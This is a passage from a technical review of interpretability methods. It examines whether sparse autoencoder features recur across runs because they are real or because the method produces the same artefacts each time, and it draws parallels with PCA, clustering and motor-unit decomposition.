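Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on Llama and found that all of them needed many more features than a surface has dimensions, which is a sign of dilution. For calendar years, most SAEs learned some features for the last digit, each active once every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade. For days of the week, the shape of the patches depended on the type of SAE. TopK SAEs divided the space by angle, while SAEs with an L1 penalty used straight boundaries.

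In synthetic data with 48 known surfaces, the surfaces were captured best when about four features were active at a time. They shattered when fewer features were active and became diluted when more were. This may be one reason TopK features recur less often when k is large.

Bhalla and colleagues argue that SAEs trained from different seeds learn different components because the same surfaces can be covered in different, equally valid ways. This is plausible, but they mainly compare types of SAE, not seeds, so they do not show how much of the difference between seeds it explains.

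### Features that split and merge

Dictionary size also affects which features an SAE learns. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared eight SAEs trained on layer 8 of GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 features. They inserted single features from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. The error fell if the feature carried information that the smaller SAE lacked, and rose if the smaller SAE already represented that information, because the combined SAE then included it twice.

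Both cases were common. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of them responded to "make sure", and its cosine similarity with the nearest feature in the smallest SAE was about 0.3. The smallest SAE's error was 0.59 higher on inputs that activated this feature than on other inputs, while the second-smallest SAE's error was 0.29 higher. The feature was therefore missing because the smallest SAE was too small to include it, so its absence is not evidence that it was noise.

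Other features split. In an earlier study by Bricken and colleagues, a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, became three in a larger SAE: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text. Features can also merge. If a network represents three colours and three shapes, a small SAE can use six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger SAE can use nine, one for each combination, so that only one is active. Training favours the second solution because it is sparser, even though colour and shape are separate in the network.

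Merged features are hard to match. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular and equally strong, the direction for "blue square" has a cosine of 0.707 with each of them, just above the threshold of 0.7. A slightly stronger contribution from the shape would make the match with "blue" fail. Two runs of the same size can also differ in this way if one uses its room to merge colours with shapes and the other uses it to merge something else.

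Leask and colleagues tested whether large SAEs contain merged features by training a second SAE on the directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" rebuilt each of the 49,152 directions from about four of its own 2,304 directions. A feature for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into parts such as scientists, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E. A language model given descriptions of a feature's parts picked the right feature from five options 73 per cent of the time. The parts also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of similar size.

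The parts explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so the Einstein feature may also contain something specific to Einstein. Even so, the results make it hard to treat any one size as correct. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the size that suits the task, and they are unsure whether a canonical set of features exists.

### Rare and weak sources

An SAE can also miss a source that has only one correct description. An SAE has a limited number of features, and training puts them where they reduce the average error most. Leaving out a source that is active a tenth as often as another, and half as strongly, adds only a fortieth as much squared error.

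Song and colleagues simulated this with ten groups of 80 true features each and an SAE with room for only 80 features. The most common group appeared ten times as often as the rarest. The number of SAE features representing a group grew roughly with the 1.34th power of how often the group appeared, giving about 36 features for the most common group and fewer than two for the rarest. If each run recovered a random two of the rarest group's 80 true features, a feature found in one run would return in another only 2.5 per cent of the time, even though all 80 are equally real.

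Rarity can matter even when examples are plentiful. The unstable features in GPT-2 were active about 1.8 million times in a billion tokens on average, so a shortage of examples is unlikely to explain why most of them failed to recur. A shortage may explain more for the rarest features in Song and colleagues' SAEs on Pythia-160M, which, at their rates, would have been active only about 50 to 1,200 times in 500 million tokens.

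Simulated motor units offer a comparison in which the real units and their firing times are known. In simulations by Grison and colleagues, the standard algorithm found an average of 13.9 motor units per contraction. Their adaptive method found 25.9, including 98 per cent of those the standard algorithm found. The firing times from both methods matched the simulated ones almost perfectly. A rule that kept only the units found by both methods would therefore have discarded about 12 units per contraction, nearly all of them real.

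The units that only the adaptive method found had weaker signals at the skin and fewer muscle fibres. They were only slightly deeper than the others, so small size seems to have mattered more than depth. The number of units found also depended heavily on the search method. When Grison and colleagues replaced the adaptive exponent with a fixed one in the same simulated muscle, the average fell to 10.9 with an exponent of 2 and 6.4 with an exponent of 3.

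A different problem arises when motor units have nearly identical waveforms, because noise can hide the small difference between them. Two waveforms of equal size with a cosine similarity of 0.99, like those of the closest pairs in Klotz and colleagues' simulations, differ by a signal only 14 per cent as large as either. An algorithm could still separate them in a noiseless recording because they are linearly independent. But when the noise is as large as the difference, one run may return the first unit, another the second, and a third a blend of the two. Electrodes inside the muscle may still separate them.

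### Testing a group instead of a feature

The subspace that a set of features spans may recur across runs even when the individual features do not. In the example with three directions in a plane, no feature has a match in the other run, but both sets of features span the same plane. Song and colleagues suggest developing measures of agreement between subspaces to use alongside the one-to-one comparison of features.

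In a conference abstract, Gerasimov and colleagues recommend stability across seeds as a "practical faithfulness filter". Applying this filter one feature at a time will discard the unstable features of GPT-2, even though the region they share recurs.

Researchers first have to decide which features belong together. Bhalla and colleagues use an Ising model, which estimates whether each pair of features is active together more or less often than their separate frequencies and the other features would predict. Features that jointly span a surface tend to be active together more often than predicted, while features that cover separate patches, such as one for Monday and one for Thursday, are active together less often. Both patterns show that features belong to the same group. Similarity of direction is a poor guide because features that cover different parts of a surface can point in very different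 directions.

In a small test with three features each for colours, days and temperature, this method separated the groups clearly. A simpler measure of how often features are active together also did, but cosine similarity did not. Bhalla and colleagues still call the approach a workaround, because features that respond to several concepts make the groups less distinct.

A group can recur whether or not it has true parts. The plane in the synthetic data contained 20 definite features that the SAEs failed to separate. A plane in GPT-2 might also contain definite features, or the network might use the whole plane without any preferred axes. Either case would produce unstable features in a repeatable subspace.

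Groups also need their own chance level, because larger groups recur more easily by chance. When a direction in d dimensions is projected onto a random r-dimensional subspace, it keeps on average r/d of its squared length. For a plane in 32 dimensions, this is about 6 per cent. A group with enough features to span all 768 dimensions will recur perfectly in every run, whatever those features are.

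## Components that repeat and are not real

A component can recur because every run makes the same mistake. Write the pattern that one run returns as

c = s + b + e

where s is the pattern of the true source, b is an error that all runs share, and e is an error that varies independently from run to run and averages zero. The average squared difference between two runs is 2E‖e‖², and the average squared distance from the source is ‖b‖² + E‖e‖². The shared error b is missing from the first formula, so comparing runs tells a researcher only about e. Averaging many runs has the same limit, because it removes e and leaves b.

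The errors that runs share depend on what the researcher changes between them. For example, the reconstruct-and-test procedure for motor units carries a merged spike train over from the first decomposition to the second.

### Stricter repetition can make the result worse

Suppose a run returns 1,000 components. Of these, 500 correspond to sources and reappear in any other run with a probability of 0.8. Another 400 are noise and reappear with a probability of 0.01. The last 100 are artefacts of the method and reappear with a probability of 0.9. The table shows how many are left if a researcher keeps only the components that reappear in every further run:

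| Further runs | Real | Noise | Artefacts | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 400 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 | 400 | 4 | 90 | 81% |
| 2 | 320 | 0 | 81 | 80% |
| 5 | 164 | 0 | 59 | 74% |
| 10 | 54 | 0 | 35 | 61% |

If a component must appear in every run to be kept, the first repeat removes nearly all the noise. Each later run multiplies the ratio of real components to artefacts by 8/9, and artefacts outnumber real components from the fourteenth run onwards. Keeping components that appear in at least six of ten runs works better. This rule retains 97 per cent of the real components, and 83 per cent of the components it keeps are real. No other cut-off does noticeably better, because artefacts recur more reliably than real components do.

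The numbers are invented, and the outcome depends on them. If the artefacts reappeared with a probability of only 0.6, requiring all ten repeats would leave a list that is 99 per cent real. A researcher can't tell from repetition alone which situation applies. There is some reason to expect the worse one, because a systematic artefact is present throughout the data, while a real source may be weak or rare.

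### Waves in smooth data

Principal component analysis (PCA) produces a well-known artefact of this kind. Imagine ten electrodes in a row above eleven independent sources of equal strength. Nine of the sources lie between two neighbouring electrodes and reach both equally, and the two at the ends reach only the nearest electrode. Each electrode then has a correlation of 0.5 with its neighbours and zero with all the others. For such a recording, the k-th principal component has the pattern

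sin(πkj/11) at electrode j, with variance 1 + cos(πk/11)

The first component is a single broad hump across the row of electrodes. The second is positive over one half of the row and negative over the other, and each later component adds another half-wave. No source looks like this, because each reaches at most two electrodes, and no component has a cosine similarity much above 0.6 with any source.

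The waves would still pass a split-sample test. With 10,000 independent moments in each half of the recording, the first components from the two halves would have a cosine of about 0.97. The waves repeat because they come from the correlations between neighbours, which are the same in both halves.

The effect also occurs in other arrangements. Park (2024), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, analysed systems on a regular grid whose statistics are the same at every position. The principal components correspond to the waves that fit on the grid, and their variances come from the Fourier transform of the data. If nearby points are similar, the longest waves have the largest variances, so they come first.

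Population geneticists met this problem when they drew principal components of genetic data as maps. People who live near each other tend to be more closely related, so gene frequencies change gradually with distance even without a large migration. Novembre and Stephens (2008) pointed out that this alone can produce the gradients and waves that earlier researchers had read as traces of ancient migrations. Frichot, Schoville and colleagues (2012), in *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation*, describe the same periodic shapes and say they confound the signatures of specific migrations. Sampling more people from the same region would only have made the waves clearer. Frichot and colleagues instead used a model that accounts separately for the similarity between neighbouring places.

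In recordings of neurons, small differences in timing can have a similar effect. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* discusses a working-memory task in which the second and third components related to the animal's decision closely resembled the first and second time derivatives of the leading one. To show how this can happen, it considers neurons that all carry the same signal z(t). If the experimenters recorded the neurons in different sessions, each response has its own small time shift τ_i:

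y_i(t) = a_i z(t + τ_i) ≈ a_i z(t) + a_i τ_i z′(t)

The shifts add the derivative z′ to the data, and PCA returns it as a second component, although there is only one signal. This component can be substantial. If z is a bell-shaped pulse with a standard deviation of 200 milliseconds and the shifts have a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds, the second component has roughly an eighth of the variance of the first. It also appears in both parts of the data under most ways of splitting them. If the trials from each session are split in half, both halves share the same shifts. If the neurons are split into two groups, the groups have different shifts but still produce the same derivative.

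In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, a commentary on Shinn's work on such patterns, Dyer and Kording (2023) say the difficulty arises because PCA looks for the directions with the most variance, which may not match the most intuitive explanation of the data. A wave-like component may still be real, for instance if electrical activity travels across the tissue as a wave. But PCA returns similar components with or without such a wave, so finding them again is not evidence for or against one.

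### Stable clusters where there are none

Other artefacts come from the quantity that an algorithm minimises. In cluster analysis, researchers often choose the number of clusters by repeating the clustering on different samples and picking the number that gives the most stable result. In 2006, Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál showed why this can fail. For large samples, the result is stable if the minimised quantity has a single lowest point, and unstable if a symmetry in the data creates several. Stability therefore does not depend directly on whether the data contain clusters.

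The simplest example is using k-means to divide numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 into two groups. The total squared distance from the numbers to their group means is smallest when the cut is at 0.5. Although there are no groups to find, cuts fitted to two separate samples of 10,000 numbers will assign about 99.7 per cent of cases to the same groups.

A grouping can also repeat across samples without being real. If an algorithm has to divide three tight clusters of equal size, at −1, 0 and 1, into two groups, it must merge the middle cluster with one of its neighbours. Both choices fit the data equally well, so the groupings from two samples will differ about half the time. If the right-hand cluster is at 1.2 instead, merging the middle cluster with the left one fits better, and with enough data the algorithm will do this for every sample. The merged group is no more real than before,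 because it still combines two separate clusters.

A decomposition algorithm also minimises an objective function, so the same reasoning applies. Agreement between runs on large samples suggests that the function has one clear minimum, but not that this minimum lies at the true sources.

### An artefact that a split sample does catch

Independent component analysis (ICA) can turn pure noise into components with a single sharp spike when the recording is short. If 100 whitened channels contain only Gaussian noise, the reading at any one moment is a vector of length about 10. A filter that points along this vector outputs about 10 at that moment and usually between −2 and 2 at other moments. The spike adds 10⁴/T to the average fourth power of the output, where T is the number of moments. With 1,000 moments, the kurtosis of the output is about 9, so an algorithm that looks for high kurtosis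 will score the spike highly as a source. With 100,000 moments, the kurtosis is only about 0.1.

The other half of the recording doesn't contain that moment, so a run on that half will find a spike somewhere else, and the two patterns will typically have a cosine of only about 0.1 in either direction. But reruns on the same half with new seeds may well return the same spike, especially if one moment has an unusually large reading. Klotz and Rohlén's false motor units with only one spike are a similar error. This error survives a change of seed but not a change of data, whereas the waves from PCA survive both.

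### Feature absorption

In sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the preference for few active features causes its own errors. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes one that arises when one true feature implies another. For example, the word "short" always starts with S, so describing it accurately would require two active features, one for "short" and one for "starts with S".

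An SAE can represent the word "short" with one active feature instead of two. It adds the direction for "starts with S" to the feature for "short" and keeps the general "starts with S" feature inactive on that word. If the two true directions are perpendicular and each has strength 1, the separate features need a total activity of 2, while the combined feature needs √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstruct the activation perfectly, so a penalty on total activity makes the loss lower for the combined feature. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption and prove that it lowers the loss.

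They first showed this in a simulation with four true features in 50 dimensions. Feature 0 was active on 25 per cent of the inputs and the other three on 5 per cent each. When all four were independent, the SAE recovered them perfectly. When feature 1 could occur only together with feature 0, the SAE's version of feature 0 still had exactly the right direction but was inactive whenever feature 1 was present, so it missed a fifth of the inputs on which it should have been active. The SAE's version of feature 1 was a mixture of both features. Comparing decoder directions with the true directions would have given the SAE's version of feature 0 a perfect score.

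The same thing happens in language models. Chanin and colleagues tested SAEs from the Gemma Scope collection on words' first letters, because the correct answer is known. They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the first letter from the activations. One SAE feature seemed to detect words that start with S, but it failed on "short", where a feature for that word was active instead. The "short" feature pointed only slightly in the probe's direction, with a cosine of 0.12, about a fifth of the main feature's. But it was about five times as active on this word, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S" information.

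The researchers confirmed by intervention that the model used this information. Switching off the "short" feature affected the model's spelling of the word far more than switching off any other feature did. After they removed the part of the feature that pointed in the probe's direction, switching off the rest no longer had a significant effect.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Their measure counts a case only if all the main features for a letter are inactive and a single other feature clearly takes their place, so it probably underestimates how often absorption occurs. Absorption was more common in sparser SAEs and in those with larger dictionaries.

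Settings that should increase absorption, such as a smaller k, which makes a TopK SAE sparser, also raised agreement across seeds in Paulo and Belrose's experiments. They conclude that absorption is not the main reason why seeds disagree. They found no absorption in their own SAEs, but the existing measure may not suit the feed-forward outputs they used. If absorption and agreement do rise together, choosing the most repeatable setting does not protect against absorption. The loss favours absorption from any starting point, so separately trained SAEs should share the tendency, though they need not absorb the same words.

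### The wrong number of active features

An SAE can also learn wrong directions if researchers allow it too few active features. Suppose the two true features, A and B, are perpendicular and both have strength 1. A occurs alone on 20 per cent of the inputs, B alone on 10 per cent, and both together on 10 per cent. The SAE has two features but can use only one per input.

With the correct directions, it has to leave out A or B whenever both are present, which gives an average squared error of 0.1. Tilting the direction for B towards A by an angle θ changes the error to

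0.1(1 − sin 2θ) + 0.1 sin²θ

The first term is the error when A and B are both present, and the second is the new error when B occurs alone. The total is lowest at θ ≈ 32 degrees, where it is 0.038. Tilting A towards B instead would reduce it only to 0.059. Every run that finds the best solution will therefore return the same two directions, one correct and the other 32 degrees off. The wrong direction has a cosine of 1 with its counterpart in another run and 0.85 with the true B, so it would pass the usual threshold of 0.7 in both comparisons.

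In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied this problem in larger simulations. One had 50 true features in 100 dimensions, with 11 active on average. They trained SAEs that averaged 5, 11 or 18 active features. The SAE that averaged 11 learned every true feature. With 5, every feature it learned included parts of others, and with 18, many were still correct. The SAE added part of one true feature to another when the two tended to occur together, and subtracted part when they tended to exclude each other.

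Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then compared the SAE limited to 5 with one built from the true features and held to the same limit. The trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73 and the true dictionary had 4.88, so choosing by reconstruction error would have selected the wrong one. They also prove that when the limit is too low, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the loss. In a smaller simulation, they started an SAE at the correct dictionary with a limit of 1.8, just below the true number of active features, 2, and training moved it away from that dictionary.

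Therefore, neither choosing a better starting point nor comparing starting points helps. The theorem doesn't imply that all runs move to the same wrong dictionary. In the example with A and B, if the two occurred alone equally often, tilting either one would be equally good, so different seeds could disagree. When one occurs alone more often than the other, one tilt is better, and the same error repeats across seeds.

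If training starts with too low a limit, raising it later may not correct the features. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started with a limit of 2 and gradually raised it to the correct 11, the SAE still ended up with many wrong features. When they started at 20 and lowered it to 11, the SAE recovered the true features.

Nobody knows the right number of active features for real language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it from how much the directions within one dictionary overlap, because mixing features makes the directions more alike. In SAEs with 32,768 features on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap rose sharply below about 200 active features. Simple classifiers that used only a few SAE features also worked best at around 200. Many public SAEs use fewer than 100. The evidence is indirect, and they say their measure is better at ruling out clearly low values than at finding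 the exact optimum. Different features may also need different limits.

Even so, the estimate is a reason not to choose the limit by repeatability. Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M agreed most between seeds at k = 20. The estimate is for a different model, so 20 isn't necessarily too low for Pythia-160M. But if it were, high agreement between seeds would not reveal this.

A dictionary with too few features causes a related error. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) report in *Feature Hedging* that if an SAE has fewer features than the data and some true features are correlated, it merges parts of the correlated features. The merging worsens as the dictionary shrinks. They consider both conditions almost certain in language models. In Paulo and Belrose's experiments, smaller dictionaries shared more of their features across seeds, so here too the more repeatable dictionary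 may be less accurate.

### Two dictionaries with the same starting point

A shared seed can make features match between SAEs that have learned different things. Paulo and Belrose suspect that this explains the matches between layers in Gemma Scope. Suppose two features start from the same direction and training turns each independently by an angle α. In a space with many dimensions, two unrelated turns are almost perpendicular, so the cosine between the finished features is about cos²α. For α = 33 degrees, this is 0.70, which still counts as a match. A feature that hardly trained because it was almost never active would match nearly perfectly.

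The usual chance level doesn't help, because it is based on the assumption that unrelated features point in random directions. With a common seed, the features would start with a cosine of 1, and any drop from there would have to happen by chance.

Some of the agreement between layers is probably genuine. Researchers could find out how much by retraining the SAE for one layer from a new seed and repeating the matching. If the starting weights are available, a check that takes less compute is to compare each trained feature with its own starting direction. Matches between features that have barely moved should be treated as weak evidence of genuine agreement.

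### Methods that make runs agree

A program that ignored its data and printed the same dictionary every time would show perfect agreement between runs. Several methods for making SAEs more repeatable add a constraint or a selection step, and either can raise agreement without bringing the features closer to the true ones. It therefore matters whether each method also recovers known features better.

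Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on the squared weights to TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-70M. The share of features still alive after training that matched across seeds under their strict rule rose from less than 2 per cent to about 35 per cent. But the penalty also killed about 90 per cent of the features. At k = 40, 1,699 features were left, compared with 16,384 in the SAE without a penalty, so the number of shared features rose from at most about 330 to about 600.

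Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but they did not train an ordinary SAE of that size for comparison. They also did not test the method on data with known features. They did test steering, by adding a feature's direction to the model's activations and having a language model judge whether the output changed to match the feature's description. The success rate was 13.0 per cent for the penalised SAE, compared with 6.3 per cent for the unpenalised SAE. However, only 185 of the 300 features sampled from the penalised SAE had a valid description, while all 300 from the unpenalised SAE did. If features without a valid description count as failures, the penalised SAE's rate falls to 8.0 per cent, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

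**Tying features to the data.** Archetypal SAEs, which Fel and colleagues introduced for image models in 2025, build each direction as a weighted average of typical data points. This rules out many of the directions that runs with different seeds might otherwise return. Depending on the data, it can also rule out the true ones. In the earlier two-electrode example, the sources had the patterns (2, 1) and (1, 2), and each was active alone at some point, so both patterns were data points. If the electrodes had recorded only mixtures, such as (5, 4), (4, 5) and (3, 3), every weighted average would point between (5, 4) and (4, 5). No run could then return either source, however well the runs agreed. Gerasimov and colleagues tried archetypal SAEs on language-model activations but could not get competitive reconstruction, so they left the method out of their comparison.

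Gerasimov and colleagues also changed the reconstruction loss to give more weight to errors in directions where the activations vary little. They had found that unstable features contribute little to reconstruction, which suggested that the ordinary loss gives too little weight to the directions these features occupy. The new loss reduced the share of unstable features, but the SAE explained substantially less of the variance.

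Their most successful method pools the features from many seeds. It removes near-duplicates, scores each remaining feature by how often it reappears, and initializes a new SAE with the 16,384 highest-scoring features. The new SAE then trains briefly, on about two million tokens. It had far fewer unstable features than an ordinary SAE and explained almost as much variance. After the same short training, an SAE initialized with the lowest-scoring features did worse than one initialized with random weights.

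Gerasimov and colleagues then compared the pooled SAE with an ordinary TopK SAE on four tests from SAEBench, a standard set of SAE evaluations. Higher scores are better:

| Test | Ordinary SAE | Pooled SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying text with a single feature | 0.656 | 0.673 |
| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.818 | 0.850 |
| Removing an unwanted association by switching off 20 features | 0.269 | 0.258 |
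| Affecting one concept without affecting others | 0.107 | 0.090 |

The pooled SAE did slightly better on the two tests that read information from the features and slightly worse on the two that intervene on them. This is a reasonable result for a method aimed mainly at stability, but it is not clear evidence that the pooled features are closer to the ones the model uses.

The pooled SAE's features are highly repeatable partly because they were chosen for repeatability. Pooling would keep any artefact that appears in every run, including a feature with an absorbed letter. It could also lose real structure. In the synthetic data with 20 true features in one plane, pooling would rank the SAEs' versions of those features last, and it would rank the versions that recur most often above those closest to the true features.

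## Evidence other than repetition for features of a neural network

Muscle researchers can use a needle electrode to detect motor units without relying on the surface decomposition. Nobody has an equivalent for SAE features, but researchers have tried several substitutes. They have planted known features in artificial data, compared trained SAEs with partly random ones, tested whether a language model can describe what a feature responds to, and altered features to see how the network's output changes.

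### Planting known features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) planted 3,200 features as random directions in a 100-dimensional space. Each artificial activation vector was the sum of about 20 features with strengths near 1. Earlier tests of this kind typically had about two features per dimension, whereas SAEs for language models often have 32 or more. The researchers gave every SAE the correct number of features and the correct number of active features, although nobody knows either number for a real language model.

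In the simpler version of the data, all features were equally common, and TopK SAEs recovered 99.9 per cent of them. BatchTopK SAEs, JumpReLU SAEs and Matryoshka SAEs (which train nested dictionaries of several sizes at once) explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 planted features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any learned direction. TopK's success suggests that the data contained enough information to identify the features, and that the other types converged to different solutions.

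In the more realistic version, the most common features were active in about one vector in 16 and the rarest in about three per million. All four types explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them among the most common.

These shares give rare and common features equal weight. Because the frequencies are spread evenly over a logarithmic scale, the most common 7 to 9 per cent of features produce about 50 to 60 per cent of all activity, and the most common 43 per cent produce nearly 99 per cent. TopK therefore did much better than 43 per cent suggests. The features that the other three types recovered cannot account for 71 per cent of the variance, so these SAEs must have explained part of it with directions that match no planted feature.

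### How realistic the planted data are

The planted features are active independently of one another, which real features probably are not. Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data would only be harder. Correlations plausibly would make it harder, since they cause absorption and merging, but the artificial data may be harder than real activations because its active features are more crowded. With 20 active features in 100 dimensions, the other 19 typically shift the reading along any one feature's direction by √(19/100) = 0.44, almost half the feature's own strength. With 160 equally strong active features in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, the shift would be √(159/2304) = 0.26. An SAE that fails on the artificial data might therefore still work on Gemma.

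*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides data built from 16,384 planted features, with correlations and a hierarchy among them. Of these features, 10,880 form 128 trees. A feature in a tree can be active only if its parent is, and two features with the same parent are never active together. When Korznikov and colleagues trained their four types of sparse autoencoder on these data with 100 active features, the average best cosine similarity with a planted feature was 0.83 for TopK and between 0.38 and 0.50 for the others. All four explained at least 84 per cent of the variance.

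Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower-bound test. If an SAE fails on data that are sums of sparse directions, there is little reason to trust it on a language model. A success is less informative, because it carries over only if the language model's activations are also sums of sparse directions, which is the assumption in question.

### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

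Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on real activations, where they had no true features to compare with. They trained ordinary SAEs and three baselines, each with a part that could learn little or nothing:

- **Random decoder.** The directions stay fixed at random values, and only the encoder learns.
- **Nearly random decoder.** Each direction can move, but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
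- **Random encoder.** Fixed random weights largely decide which inputs activate a feature. Training adjusts only the activation threshold and the decoder.

The researchers reasoned that if the usual tests measure whether an SAE has learned meaningful features, a trained SAE should clearly beat all three. The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 features on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

| SAE | Explained variance | Classifying text with one feature | Causal editing |
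|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Nearly random decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The classification test, also called sparse probing, picks the feature that best separates two kinds of text. Random guessing scores 0.5 on this test. In the editing test, the experimenter replaces some feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The language model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. The score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

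A language model's descriptions of features predicted when those features would be active with 0.87 accuracy for the nearly random decoder and 0.90 for the trained SAE.

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs. They report baseline scores of 0.87 for descriptions, 0.69 for classification and 0.73 for editing, against 0.90, 0.72 and 0.72 for trained SAEs, but the baseline scores do not all come from the same baseline. The random decoder scored 0.69 on classification and 0.55 on editing, while the nearly random decoder scored 0.66 and 0.73. Across two language models and three layers, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on classification and 20 of 30 on editing, even with only three seeds for each.

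The nearly random decoder can also learn directions that partly match true features. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point r can be written as 0.8r + 0.6u, where u is a unit vector perpendicular to r. Training can set u to any such vector, so the trained direction can have a cosine of 0.6 with almost any true feature. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given true direction has practically no chance of lying within the permitted range of any starting point, which rules out a close match but still allows a partial one.

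Their own results suggest that the learned part matters for editing. When they raised the required cosine to 0.95, which limits the overlap with a true feature to about 0.31, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68. The score was 0.56 with a completely fixed decoder and the same kind of starting directions. Classification scores showed no such trend, probably because they depend only on when features are active, and all these baselines had a trained encoder.

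In other layers, the editing test could hardly distinguish a good SAE from a useless one. An SAE that changes nothing should score about 0.5, because it never changes the intended fact and always preserves the others. At layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, one random-decoder baseline explained none of the variance and classified text no better than chance, yet it scored 0.49 on editing, compared with 0.53 for the trained SAE. This supports the researchers' point that a respectable score does not show that an SAE's features are real.

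### What the baselines leave open

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. Their argument is weaker when they use the tests to draw conclusions about the features. They found that TopK baselines with random parts also did well on real activations, and inferred that TopK's success with planted features was an artefact of the simple data. But if the tests cannot distinguish good features from random ones, similar scores do not show that the trained TopK SAE failed to find real features.

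Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran each of these tests five times on the same SAE to measure its precision. A difference between two single-run scores was reliable only if it was at least 0.035 for one-feature classification, or 0.016 for descriptions. By that standard, the gap between 0.69 and 0.72 is too small to interpret from single runs.

By the same thresholds, the pooled SAE that Gerasimov and colleagues built from repeatable features has a gain of 0.017 in classification, which is within the noise, and a gain of 0.032 in descriptions, which probably exceeds it. Its small losses on the two intervention tests mean little, because Chanin found that both tests can give worse scores the longer an SAE trains, and recommends against using them. The most reliable test in the audit was a version of the classification test with 113 data sets instead of five.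 Repeating the random baselines on that version would show more clearly how much training improves the features.

A harder task can also separate trained dictionaries from random ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) replaced a trained encoder that had 131,072 features with a random one, keeping the average number of active features about the same (123 against 128). The random dictionary did worse than the language model's plain activations on every version of the matching task. On two libraries of formal mathematics, the trained SAE did much better than every control. This is good evidence that this SAE had learned something useful for the task, although the comparison is not perfectly matched, because 11 per cent of the random features were never active in the sample used to set the threshold.

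Korznikov and colleagues may also have compared the directions with their starting points too early in training. They introduced the nearly random decoder because most directions had hardly moved after the first 5 to 10 per cent of training, although reconstruction was already close to its final level. Liu's experiments showed that directions can keep changing long after reconstruction has levelled off, so comparing them early reveals little about the finished features.

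### Descriptions of an untrained network

The random baselines replace part of the SAE and keep the trained language model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) instead trained ordinary TopK SAEs on both trained Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and copies of these models with random weights. In some copies, each set of random weights had the same mean and variance as the original set it replaced.

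A language model wrote a description of each of 100 features per SAE from examples, then had to distinguish passages with the right tokens highlighted from passages with the wrong ones highlighted. The scores for trained and random networks overlapped in the larger models, but the gap was wider in small models such as Pythia-70M. Scores were close to chance in a further control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, so that no feature could respond consistently to a word. A feature therefore needs a consistent trigger in the text to score well, but it can score well even in an untrained network.

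Heap and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the sparse structure is already in the text, and random layers preserve it. Suppose that an input is x = Dz + ε, where z contains a few active items, such as the identity of the current word, the columns of D are their patterns, and ε is noise. A layer that multiplies the input by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + Wε

The result is again a sparse sum with the same activities z and new patterns WD. An SAE can recover these activities even though W is random.

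The second explanation is that random networks make their inputs look sparser. Heap and colleagues passed data constructed to be sparse and Gaussian noise through a small random network. SAEs needed far fewer active features to describe the sparse inputs than the Gaussian ones, but the difference was much smaller for the network's outputs. The random network therefore seems to produce some apparent sparsity whatever its input. Their simulations support both explanations but don't settle which matters more in language models.

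The features of the random networks were simpler, however. They tended to respond to one token or a few, whereas features of the trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* called the result valid, but said that the sampled features from random networks were single-token ones and that the method of scoring descriptions explains part of the similarity. Heap and colleagues also mention an earlier study of chess, in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They suggest that useful chess concepts, unlike words, may not be sparse in the input.

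A readable description is therefore good evidence that a feature follows a pattern in the text, but weak evidence that the network uses the feature in its computation. Recurrence across seeds distinguished the trained GPT-2 from its random copy better than descriptions did, so the two tests measure different things.

### Ablating and steering

The most direct way to find out whether a network uses a feature is to change it. If the feature has activity f and direction d, ablation removes its contribution from the activation vector, and steering adds a chosen amount c of the direction:

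x → x − f·d (ablation)

x → x + c·d (steering)

The rest of the network then runs on the altered vector, and the researcher compares the new output with the original output. If a change along d affects the output, later layers must be sensitive to d. Neither a rerun of the SAE nor a knockoff test can show this.

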